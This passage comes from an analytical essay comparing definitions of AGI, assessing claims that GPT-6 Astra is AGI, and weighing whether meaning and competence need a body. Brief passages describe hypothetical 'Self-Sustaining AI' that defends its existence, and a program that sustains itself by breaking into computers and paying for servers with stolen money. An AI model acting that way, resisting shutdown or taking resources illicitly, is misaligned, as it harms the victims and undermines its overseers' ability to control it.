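Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list ten parts of cognition, but not the same ten. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The researchers leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to measure it separately.

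Burnell and colleagues list motor movements under "generation", the ability to produce outputs, alongside speech, text and control of a computer. The two frameworks therefore differ on whether movement counts as a mental ability. A chatbot that can't move anything could in principle get full marks under Hendrycks and colleagues' framework. Under the DeepMind framework it would lack one kind of output, though how much that would affect its results depends on which tasks testers choose and how they weight them. The DeepMind framework doesn't necessarily require a robot, since a simulated or remotely operated arm might be enough.

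The bigger difference is the human standard, for which Burnell and colleagues want a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. These people would do the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, testers would report the percentage of the sample that the machine beats. The tasks would stay private so that developers couldn't train on them, and an independent party would check the results.

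There is no official pass mark. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten can match the cognitive abilities of at least half the people in the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match those of almost anyone in it.

Most people would not meet these standards. Half the sample is above the median on any one faculty, but if the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2^10) would be above the median on all of them. The true share would be larger, because people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, but it would still be a minority. Hardly anyone would reach the 99th percentile on all ten. A machine could therefore have a better profile than most humans and still fail to be "human-level"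 by this standard.

The framework has the best human comparison of the four, but Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with profiles of hypothetical systems because they judged that existing tests weren't good enough to profile real ones. In March 2026, they announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the areas where they saw the largest gaps.

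The four definitions compare as follows.

| Definition | What it covers | Human standard | Threshold | Needs a body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | "Humans", with no further detail | Better than humans at "most" of it | Depends on how "most" is counted |
| Levels of AGI (2023) | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Unskilled people at the lowest level, then skilled adults | A separate bar for each level | No |
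| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Ten equally weighted abilities | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | 100% | No |
| Burnell and colleagues (2026) | Ten faculties | A representative sample of adults with secondary education | None fixed; percentile on each faculty | Not necessarily, but movement is one of the outputs |

### Staying alive and doing AI research are separate categories

The ten abilities or faculties in these lists don't include what a system wants. Burnell and colleagues say that a system's "propensities", meaning what it tends to do and how willing it is to take risks, need separate tests. The popular story about AGI is mostly about propensities, so perfect scores on all ten abilities wouldn't confirm it.

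Hendrycks and colleagues also name two of the later steps. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate on its own indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. "Recursive AI" can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, and so create markedly more advanced systems. They say that strategically important types of AI such as these can arrive before or after AGI.

Either could plausibly come first. A fairly stupid program that was good at breaking into computers and paying for server time with stolen money might sustain itself for years without being able to follow a film or do geometry. A research system could design better models but have an AGI score below 100 because it was hopeless at music. Conversely, a system with full marks might run only when a customer paid for it and do nothing to stop its owner from switching it off.

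Recursive AI seems more closely tied to general ability than Self-Sustaining AI does, because research draws on reasoning, planning, mathematics and memory. But Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching one well-educated adult, and most well-educated adults can't run an AI laboratory. Getting from their AGI to their Recursive AI would take specialised skill, permission and a large number of chips.

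### The announcements about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told the press briefing that people might come to see this model as the arrival of AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had achieved AGI but left users to decide. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X, without qualification, that "AGI has arrived".

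AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, notes that neither statement came with a definition, test or standard of evidence. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman did give a definition, "systems generally smarter than humans", and attributes it to OpenAI's charter. This differs from the charter wording that Scientific American quotes and omits the part about work, which was the part that could be checked. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, held before the launch, Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but that it hadn't happened that way.

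Huang had made a similar claim in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’*. According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Huang defined AGI that time as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but didn't mention this definition in September. It has the same flaw as the profit test, because a company can reach that value through luck, timing or one very good narrow product. A machine that could found one might still lack a basic ability, such as remembering its customers. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra founding such a company remains "a hypothetical" until somebody shows a real example.

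Huang also has money at stake. According to The Next Web, Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. The site rightly notes that this doesn't make his claim false. But his financial interest makes his word weak evidence, so the claim has to be judged on the test results.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. It reports lower scores on tests of computer use, software engineering and professional work: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. This looks like the same jagged pattern as GPT-5's, at a much higher level. But we can't compare these percentages with each other without human scores on the same tasks, because 41% on one test could be better than most professionals would do, while 73% on another could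 be worse. Astra also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize, which runs that benchmark, said it wasn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

AGI Society compared Astra with the many tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, and found no direct results for Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain.

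The comparison also exposes a subtler mistake, which is to add together the abilities of different systems when a definition of AGI applies to one system at a time. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. Crediting the proof to "OpenAI's AI" treats these two systems as one.

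Judged by the four definitions, the announcements claim more than the evidence supports. Astra would certainly qualify as Emerging AGI on the DeepMind grid, but so did chatbots three years earlier. Testers would need to compare it with people across a broad range of tasks to place it at the Competent level or on the percentiles of the 2026 framework. The charter requires better performance than people at most valuable work, and scores between 41% and 73% on tests of such work don't establish that. Astra seems unable to get the full marks that Hendrycks and colleagues require as long as it lacks lasting memory. It hasn't been shown to meet three of the definitions, though that doesn't mean it has failed them.

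Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* defends the claim with a definition the consultancy had published a year earlier. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. It argues that Astra qualifies because Astra wrote its own software libraries in the middle of unfamiliar games. Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria in advance, but the first of its four stages requires little breadth. A stage-one system has to carry out connected tasks over days, identify gaps in its own knowledge and refine its actions using memory and self-critique. However, it only has to be effective within a specific domain, under close supervision, and a system confined to one domain is roughly what most people mean by narrow AI. Forrester also calls this stage "competent", a label unrelated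 to the Competent level on DeepMind's grid.

### Whether language models were already general

In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains access to everything else. Predicting words well already takes knowledge of the world, and once a model can follow instructions in words, a user can ask it for an unlimited range of things. It can also use other programs for tasks it does poorly.

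Some patients with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so human reasoning is separate from language. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between the two.

He argues well for the breadth of these systems. A single program that drafts a contract, explains a joke and writes code differs in kind from a chess engine, and "narrow" is a poor word for it. But a system can attempt any task without doing it well, and the definitions that matter for the popular story all include a level of performance. In the terms of the DeepMind grid, he has shown that these systems belong in the general column, but not that they rank very high in it.

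Marcus and a co-author answered the essay in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, objecting that language models hardly met the classical criteria, which Marcus had earlier compiled in consultation with Goertzel and Legg. In the later *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written before Astra, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who say AGI has arrived are confusing high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Private tests are harder to game, so this objection has less force against a good result on hidden problems than on published ones. The gap between tests and jobs remains, because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a scoring rule, and ordinary work often has neither.

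The economist Basil Halperin ran into that gap when he asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It managed, but he told Roytburg that he "had to sit there babysitting it for three hours". One anecdote about an older model is weak evidence about Astra, but it shows why the charter includes the word "autonomous", because a system can finish a job and still need a person to supervise it.

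Other critics object to how models learn. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to train on the whole internet or use vast amounts of computing power to answer simple queries. It would be more compact than a human and would have read far less, yet it would learn and reason better. This is close to Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in learning. No human meets Bach's standard, since it requires doing better than people with less. None of the four definitions penalizes a system for the size of its training data. An employer who wants a translation won't care how many books the translator had to read. But a system that needs a million examples is no use where few exist, as with a rare disease that has forty known patients or a machine that exists in only one factory.

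Goertzel, who put AGI on the cover of a book, has used Astra and says it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. He also says it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint doesn't count against Astra, because AGI only requires matching people. A machine that could do everything Goertzel can would pass almost any version of the test, but his remark leaves open how much of what he does Astra can do. The creative spark is more relevant but hard to define. Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out of their ten faculties, partly because judging the quality of new ideas is so subjective, and suggest testing ingredients such as the ability to produce many distinct ideas.

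### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

Marcus answered within hours of Huang posting his announcement. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus pointed instead to a list of ten tasks he had drawn up in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and is more optimistic than Marcus about AI progress.

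*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* turns the list into a bet between Marcus and Brundage. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide.

They expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks:

- Watch a new film, follow the twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
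- Read a new novel and answer questions about the characters' motives that go beyond the literal text.
- Write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times*, with no made-up facts.
- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.

Two more tasks require a human expert's skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four push the limits of the most able people: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

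Ten separate programs wouldn't count, though the bet allows some tailoring to each task, because people also study before they write a screenplay. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

A system that did all the ordinary and expert tasks would score six, short of the eight needed to win. It would also have to do at least two of the four top-level tasks, which almost no human could do, so Forrester has a point when it complains that this moves the bar for AGI towards superintelligence. Roytburg presents the ten tasks as a way of spelling out the "well-educated adult" definition, but Marcus and Brundage wrote them ten months before that definition appeared, and the tasks are much harder than it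 requires.

The bet's wording is more careful than either side's use of it. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight out of ten would be *strong evidence* for the "G" in AGI, but they don't say that a lower score would rule AGI out. Passing would be impressive, but failing to write Oscar-calibre screenplays can't show that Astra isn't general, just as it can't show that a plumber or a judge isn't.

The first four tasks are more useful for judging Astra, because a general machine ought to do all of them reliably. In early 2025 Marcus forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. Astra's results since then on unfamiliar interactive games count in its favour on the fourth task, and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the tenth, but neither is conclusive. The agreed test for the tenth is 20 successes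 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, so one famous proof is not enough.

### Learning on the job

The objection about memory is the strongest, because it concerns something nearly every employee does and it applies to GPT-5 as well as GPT-4. Forrester, which wants to call Astra an AGI, concedes that "the learning dies with the run". Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but it retains nothing about the game in the next session unless the harness has saved something.

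Brockman answers that the harness can save plenty. He told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in its weights or in a file, as long as it learns from its user and adapts. He said that two years earlier, people expected models to need enormous inputs to keep track of long work, but a simple scratchpad for notes has turned out to go "unreasonably far".

Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the scratchpad another contortion, but their own tests don't clearly exclude it. A system that wrote down the plot of last weekend's film and read its notes today could describe the main conflict, and a grader who saw only the answer might award the points. Burnell and colleagues agree with Brockman in principle, since their framework assesses what a system accomplishes regardless of the mechanism. They seem right, because people also rely on diaries and filing cabinets,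 and we don't take this to mean that they can't remember anything.

Notes are fine for recording an address or a house style, but they work much less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as telling a nervous customer from a dishonest one. A trainee who has handled 500 complaints is better at this than one who has read a good memo about them. A model whose weights never change is like the second trainee, except that it has to reread the memo each time it starts work.

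Testers could measure how much this matters by giving a system and some new employees the same month of unfamiliar work, and letting both keep whatever notes they like. If the system improved as much as the employees did between the first week and the last, it would hardly matter where the system kept its memories.

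## Whether words and symbols need a body to have meaning

None of the four working definitions of AGI clearly requires a body, but it might still be impossible to build a machine that meets them without giving it one. The best-known argument for this is about meaning, and it has three steps:

1. A machine can't be generally intelligent unless the symbols it works with mean something to it.
2. Symbols get their meaning only through contact with the things they stand for.
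3. Only a body can provide that contact.

If all three steps are right, a program that has only ever processed text can't become an AGI, however well it writes. But people who accept one step often reject another, and the most famous arguments don't establish the third.

### A dictionary in an unknown language

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, proposed that a suitably organised system for manipulating symbols has everything it needs for general intelligent action. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected in 1990 that such a system cannot connect its symbols to the things they stand for. He called this the symbol grounding problem and illustrated it with a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese looks up a word and finds only more Chinese characters, and looking those up never leads to an actual object.

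A learner can still pick up a good deal this way. Suppose a dictionary defines a glorp as a small frand and a frand as a kind of melk. The learner can correctly conclude that every glorp is a melk, but has no idea whether the words refer to birds, boats or coins. Harnad calls this meaning "parasitic" because it exists only for people who already know the language. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) applies the same reasoning to systems that learn statistical associations between words, and treats grounding as a requirement for general intelligence.

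According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), Harnad proposed to solve the problem by connecting basic symbols to two kinds of sensory representation. One kind preserves the pattern an object makes on the senses, while the other picks out the features members of a category share. A neural network could learn both, and a symbolic system could then build on them. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a striped horse".

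This solution requires senses, but not obviously legs or hands. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) attributes the connection to a material system with sensors and "possibly" effectors, the parts that act on the world. A fixed camera might therefore be enough for Harnad's purposes, and the third step of the argument needs other support.

### Searle's room and the robot

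John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, seems at first to support the idea that symbols need a body to have meaning. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with English rules for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules and passes back excellent answers. They think they are dealing with a Chinese speaker, but Searle doesn't understand a word. He argued that a computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

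One response, known as the robot reply, was to put the computer inside a robot. With a camera to see hamburgers and arms to pick them up, the machine would have the contact with the world that the man in the room lacks. Searle answered by imagining the room inside the robot. Some of the characters now come from the camera and others drive the arms, but the man doesn't know that. He still matches shapes by rule and still doesn't understand anything. Searle added that anyone who makes the robot reply gives up the original claim, because they accept that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding by itself.

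*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) makes a similar complaint about a robot that learns to communicate by interacting with its surroundings. The robot's programmers, rather than the robot itself, decided what counts as successful communication. The robot may model part of what language does, but the paper argues that a model of a process, such as lactation, does not produce what the process itself produces.

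If Searle is right, putting a program in a robot gives it no more understanding than it has on a desktop computer. Many of his critics think the whole system in his Chinese room thought experiment might understand Chinese even if the man inside the room doesn't.

His argument also has little bearing on AGI, because AGI concerns what a machine can do and the argument assumes that the room's answers are perfect. The first step is relevant to AGI only if the kind of meaning it refers to affects performance.

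### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller make a prediction about how programs trained only to predict text will perform. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. A program trained only to predict text is given millions of expressions but never the i that goes with any of them, and they argue that it therefore can't learn how the two are related.

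In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the underwater cable. It is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict how one castaway will answer the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then the remaining castaway sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which has worked before. Finally, a bear chases the castaway, who has a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus can't help. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, responded "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a version of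 the bear question in 2019.

That prediction now looks wrong. By 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, as Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out. In their version of the story, the octopus performs perfectly and the castaways never notice the switch. This makes the story much more like Searle's room and leaves only the question of whether the octopus's messages mean anything to it.

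Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that a system could learn meaning from enough text. They replied that people keep finding new things to say, so the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. This overlooks the possibility of learning general patterns that also apply to new messages. The octopus had also heard only two people chatting, whereas a modern model has been trained on survival guides and engineering manuals.

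Their argument doesn't cover most current systems, so they could still be right about pure text prediction. They accept that a program could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from conversations marked to show which requests succeeded. They also accept that unit tests, which state what software should produce for a given input, provide partial grounding. A current model that processes pictures and tests the code it writes has access to more than text, even without a body.

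Bender and Koller also appeal to research on children. Babies learning English can pick up the distinctive sounds of Mandarin from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months don't learn an object's name when somebody says it from behind a screen, but they do when the speaker is paying attention to the object with them. This is good evidence that children need other people to learn language. It doesn't settle whether a machine does, since a machine with vastly more text might learn language in a way no child could.

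### Referring to things without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière, both philosophers, argue that a language model's internal states can refer to things in the world even if the model has no senses. They begin by separating five things that people call grounding. The word "dog" might be connected to:

- actual dogs;
- the sight and sound of dogs, as the system represents them;
- other words, such as "pet" and "furry";
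- what another speaker means by "dog";
- a store of facts about dogs.

Only the first kind of grounding connects a symbol to something in the world. Harnad's solution links the word "dog" to a stored image, which is another representation, and we still need to explain why that image is about dogs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only the first kind matters here, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

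The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for this kind of grounding. First, the internal state must carry information about the thing, through some chain of causes. This condition isn't sufficient, because smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, and so can't misrepresent it. Second, a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. For example, evolution kept some neurons in the brain's visual system because they respond to edges, so if one fires when there is no edge, its firing is an error.

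They think language models can meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote the text the models are trained on. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near it. They learned about it from others, who may also have learned about it secondhand, and they are still talking about uranium. On this view, a model that learned about uranium from people's writing would be talking about it too.

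The second condition depends mainly on the later rounds of training that reward answers people prefer. Raters rank answers by standards that include truthfulness, and a second program learns to predict their rankings and supplies the rewards. If raters keep preferring "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, training preserves the internal states that lead to "Canberra", and those states succeed because Canberra is in fact the capital.

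In a blog post with the same title, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough without this later training. Their example is models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game. Researchers have found internal states in such models that track the board position and affect which move the model predicts. Keeping track of the board makes the next move easier to predict, so training favours those states.

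The weakest part of the case is the human raters. They reward answers that agree with their beliefs, so if they all share a mistake, training will strengthen it as much as it would a fact. The uranium example also has a gap, because a person who learns about uranium from a book already knows about rocks, metal and being ill from direct experience, which a model trained only on text lacks. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that depending completely on other people's contact with the world differs substantially from the biological case.

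Wojciech Kryszak raised another objection in a comment on the post. Engineers also tune simple industrial controllers, such as those that hold a temperature steady, until their internal states guide successful behaviour. If such tuning is enough for reference, a heating system can refer to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière might accept this, because they claim only that internal states can be about the world, even in a system that has no mind and doesn't understand language. That is much less than most people want from "meaning", but it is enough to undermine the claim that only a body can connect a symbol to a thing.

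They also deny that a body is enough to give words meaning. Attaching a language model to a robot doesn't change the model's own states if separate software turns its sentences into movements. They also imagine a brain implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lifetimes. A program trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have as much sensory detail as any human, but it would never have touched anything itself. They see more promise in newer robot models whose training combines perception, action and success.

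### Grounding as the real requirement

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan of the University of Southern California accept the second step of the argument but reject the third. They define grounding as tying symbols to things in a reality outside the symbols, and embodiment as being present in physical space. They then define intelligence as having four properties and ask what each one requires.

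| Property | What it needs | Needs grounding? | Needs a body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | A way to rank some situations as better than others | Yes | No |
| Prediction | Patterns in data | No | No |
| Understanding of causes | Acting, then observing the result, in an environment with consistent rules | Yes | No |
| Learning from experience | A ranking of situations and a method for reaching better ones | Yes | No |

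The outside reality can be digital. When an agent deletes a file, then tries to open it and fails, the word "file" is connected to something the agent has acted on. The agent's contact with files is arguably more direct than its human user's, since the user sees only an icon.

Ma and Narayanan imagine an agent on a server that can browse the internet, keep notes and write its own tools. A person asks it to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. The agent sells code fixes and small programs, compares how much each line of work earns and expands the best ones. The person moves the money and gets past checks designed to block bots, but the agent has to come up with the ideas. They conclude that an agent without a body could do arbitrarily complex tasks as well as its human partner, although it relies on the partner's body for a few errands.

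The conclusion depends heavily on the definition of intelligence. Ma and Narayanan derive their four properties from five existing definitions, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's. They leave out consciousness, emotion and the ability to invent new goals, which they regard as human traits, and say that an uncaring program that only follows instructions could be intelligent. On this view, the second claim in the popular argument does not follow from the first.

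Ma and Narayanan also say that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition, because a program that lives on the internet can master its surroundings without knowing how a full cup behaves. This argument doesn't apply to AGI, since people's cognitive tasks include a lot of reasoning about objects like cups and, in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, falling glass bottles. More usefully, Ma and Narayanan point out that programs have learned concepts such as gravity from visual input alone, so physical intuition is possible without a body. They concede that learning this way is extremely inefficient, and that having a body may be the only practical way to gain physical intuition.

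They even expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems. That already looks doubtful, because the most capable general systems of 2026 are language models without bodies. The expectation could still be right if none of these systems counts as intelligent.

Ma and Narayanan claim that intelligence requires grounding, but their standard for grounding is inconsistent. They cite programs that mastered chess and Go as evidence that learning from experience doesn't need a body. But a win at Go exists only within the rules of Go. If the game counts as an outside reality, nearly any program that receives a score is grounded, and the requirement excludes very little. Elsewhere they say that rewards must connect to usefulness in the real world, which would exclude the game programs they rely on.

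### Maps inside language models

Researchers have also looked inside models for information about the world that the text describes. They feed a model the names of cities and record the internal numbers that each name produces. Then they fit a simple formula that predicts a city's latitude and longitude from those numbers, and test it on cities they held back. If it works, the model must have picked up some geography from its training text.

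Coelho Mollo and Millière report that Liétard and colleagues tested several language models in 2021 on predicting geographic coordinates and shared borders. All of the models beat chance, and larger ones did better. In 2022 Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their red, green and blue codes, and it did well at producing codes for other colours. Ma and Narayanan cite Gurnee and Tegmark, who reported in 2024 that models represent both space and time in a form that can be read with a simple formula.

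These results show that text carries a surprising amount of information about places and colours. But a match between a model's states and the world doesn't prove that those states refer to anything, because matches are easy to find. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 could record the heights of three children or the order in which they arrived at school, and you can't tell which from the numbers alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, so they also require a chain of causes and a history of selection for reference.

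### Flowers, torsos and colour words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison between models and people. It found that text conveys some parts of a concept much better than others. It used about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two large surveys. In one, 829 people rated words for seven general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting they are. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through movements of five parts of the body.

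The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, and ran each model four times. They checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as closely as people agreed with one another.

| Kind of rating | Example | Comparisons in which models matched human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General qualities | How exciting is "flower"? | 16 of 28 (57%) |
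| Senses | How much do you experience it by smelling? | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Movement | How much do you experience it using your torso? | 2 of 20 (10%) |

GPT-4's results complicate what looks like good evidence that a body matters to meaning. GPT-4 produced all six of the matches on senses and movement. For touch, and for movements of the hand and arm, its ratings agreed with individual people's more closely than those people's ratings agreed with one another, although it has no hands and had never touched anything. This may be partly because one person's ratings are erratic, while a model's are closer to an average.

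GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the qualities most closely linked to sight. The strength of that link accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, compared with 26% for Gemini's gains over PaLM. Training on images probably helped, but the models also differed in other ways that their makers haven't fully disclosed. Even with images, Gemini didn't match human agreement on any of the senses.

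Xu and colleagues conclude that real-world interaction is probably essential for a full human-like grasp of how things look, feel and move. They also mention that the scores on movement may be low simply because people write less about it. If so, video or better descriptions could close part of the gap. All four models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

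The ratings also measure how well a model reports human experience, not whether its words refer to anything. Someone born without a sense of smell might give "flower" an odd rating for smell, but it would be strange to conclude that they don't know what flowers are or can't talk about them.

People blind from birth are a real example of this case. Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such people represented and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do, despite never having seen red or blue. So the second step is false if it means that speakers need their own contact with everything they talk about. Other people's words can supply at least part of what that contact would provide.

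Studies of blind people don't show that words alone can supply all meaning. Blind people have bodies, and Xu and colleagues note that touch and internal sensations overlap with visual knowledge. A blind child who holds an apple learns its shape directly and can connect what people say about its colour to a familiar object. Many of these studies also tested a narrow range of words, such as colour words. The findings fit well with Harnad's view that some words get their meaning from direct experience and the rest are defined using those words. No one has language without ever having had any senses, so there is no proper human comparison for a text-only model.

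Xu and colleagues quote an estimate that GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. A blind teenager has learned language from much less, which suggests that direct experience makes learning far more efficient even where it isn't strictly necessary.

### If a camera or a simulation will do

Suppose a system learns from text and video, operates a computer, and tries things out in a simulated kitchen. Whether it refutes the third step depends on what counts as a body. If any sensor counts, a server with a webcam has a body, and the requirement to have one is trivial to meet. If a body has to move around and act in the physical world, the requirement is too strong, because astronomers can talk about galaxies that nobody will ever visit and that they observe only through instruments.

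Some words don't refer to anything a body could touch. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* gives the example of "tree", which means different things to a forester, a genealogist and a computer scientist. Arms and legs would help a machine understand the forester's trees. A computer scientist's tree is a way of arranging data, so a program can interact with it fully by reading and rearranging the data.

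Simulations are a less clear case. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT in 1968, could follow typed instructions to move virtual blocks around. Winograd had programmed the connection between the word "block" and those virtual objects. A machine can learn about wooden blocks from simulated ones only if the simulated blocks fall and slide as wooden ones do, and somebody has to check that they do. The machine is then learning from its builders' contact with real blocks, much as a reader learns from an author's experience.

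One version of the argument would survive all this. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) presents the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke's view that the right behaviour isn't enough for grounding, and that the agent's environment must also be meaningful to it in terms of its own bodily experience. Ziemke wouldn't accept a camera feed, a simulated kitchen or a perfect score on every test as enough. But a machine could do everything right and still fail this standard, so failing it wouldn't stop the machine from being an AGI.

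Even a machine without a body depends on something that is in contact with the world, and so far that has mostly been people. If it relies on their reports, it inherits their mistakes and misses whatever they never wrote down. A cook can explain how hard to tap an egg, but a beginner will still crush a few while learning. If a general machine needs a body, it is more likely to need it for skills like this than to understand the word "egg".

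## Whether learning and competence need a body

Cracking an egg is a modest achievement, but some researchers think the rest of intelligence grows out of skills like it. Their arguments often mix three claims:

- A body is part of what intelligence is, so nothing without a body can be intelligent, whatever it manages to do.
- A mind needs a body to acquire intelligence, although it might keep that intelligence after losing the body.
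- A body is the practical way to acquire intelligence. Other ways could work, but they would be slower or more expensive.

A machine that became generally competent without ever having a body would refute the claim that acquiring general competence requires one. If it did so before any robot, the claim that a body is the most practical route would also look doubtful. People who think a body is part of intelligence could still deny that the machine was intelligent, but it would be an AGI.

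### Know-how and the body as part of the mind

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI research, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that much of human intelligence is know-how rather than knowledge of facts. An instructor may tell a learner driver to change gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the engine, often while talking, and may be unable to state any rule.

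AI programs of the time consisted largely of rules, and Dreyfus thought adding more wouldn't help. "Stop at a red light" has exceptions, such as when a police officer waves traffic on, so the program needs further rules about when to apply the first one, and those have exceptions too. People escape this regress, he argued, because their bodies and needs make some things stand out. A thirsty person notices the glass of water on a desk and ignores the pens.

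Dreyfus was largely right that know-how can't be reduced to rules, but it turned out not to require a body. A neural network that plays Go learns to judge positions from millions of games, without anyone writing down how. Dreyfus conceded in the 1990s that neural networks avoided part of his objection, but he still doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they also had human needs and something like a human body. Language models now pick out the relevant part of a rambling email fairly well, though they have no bodily needs. They probably learned this from text by people who do, so they may have acquired a sense of relevance without the body that produced it.

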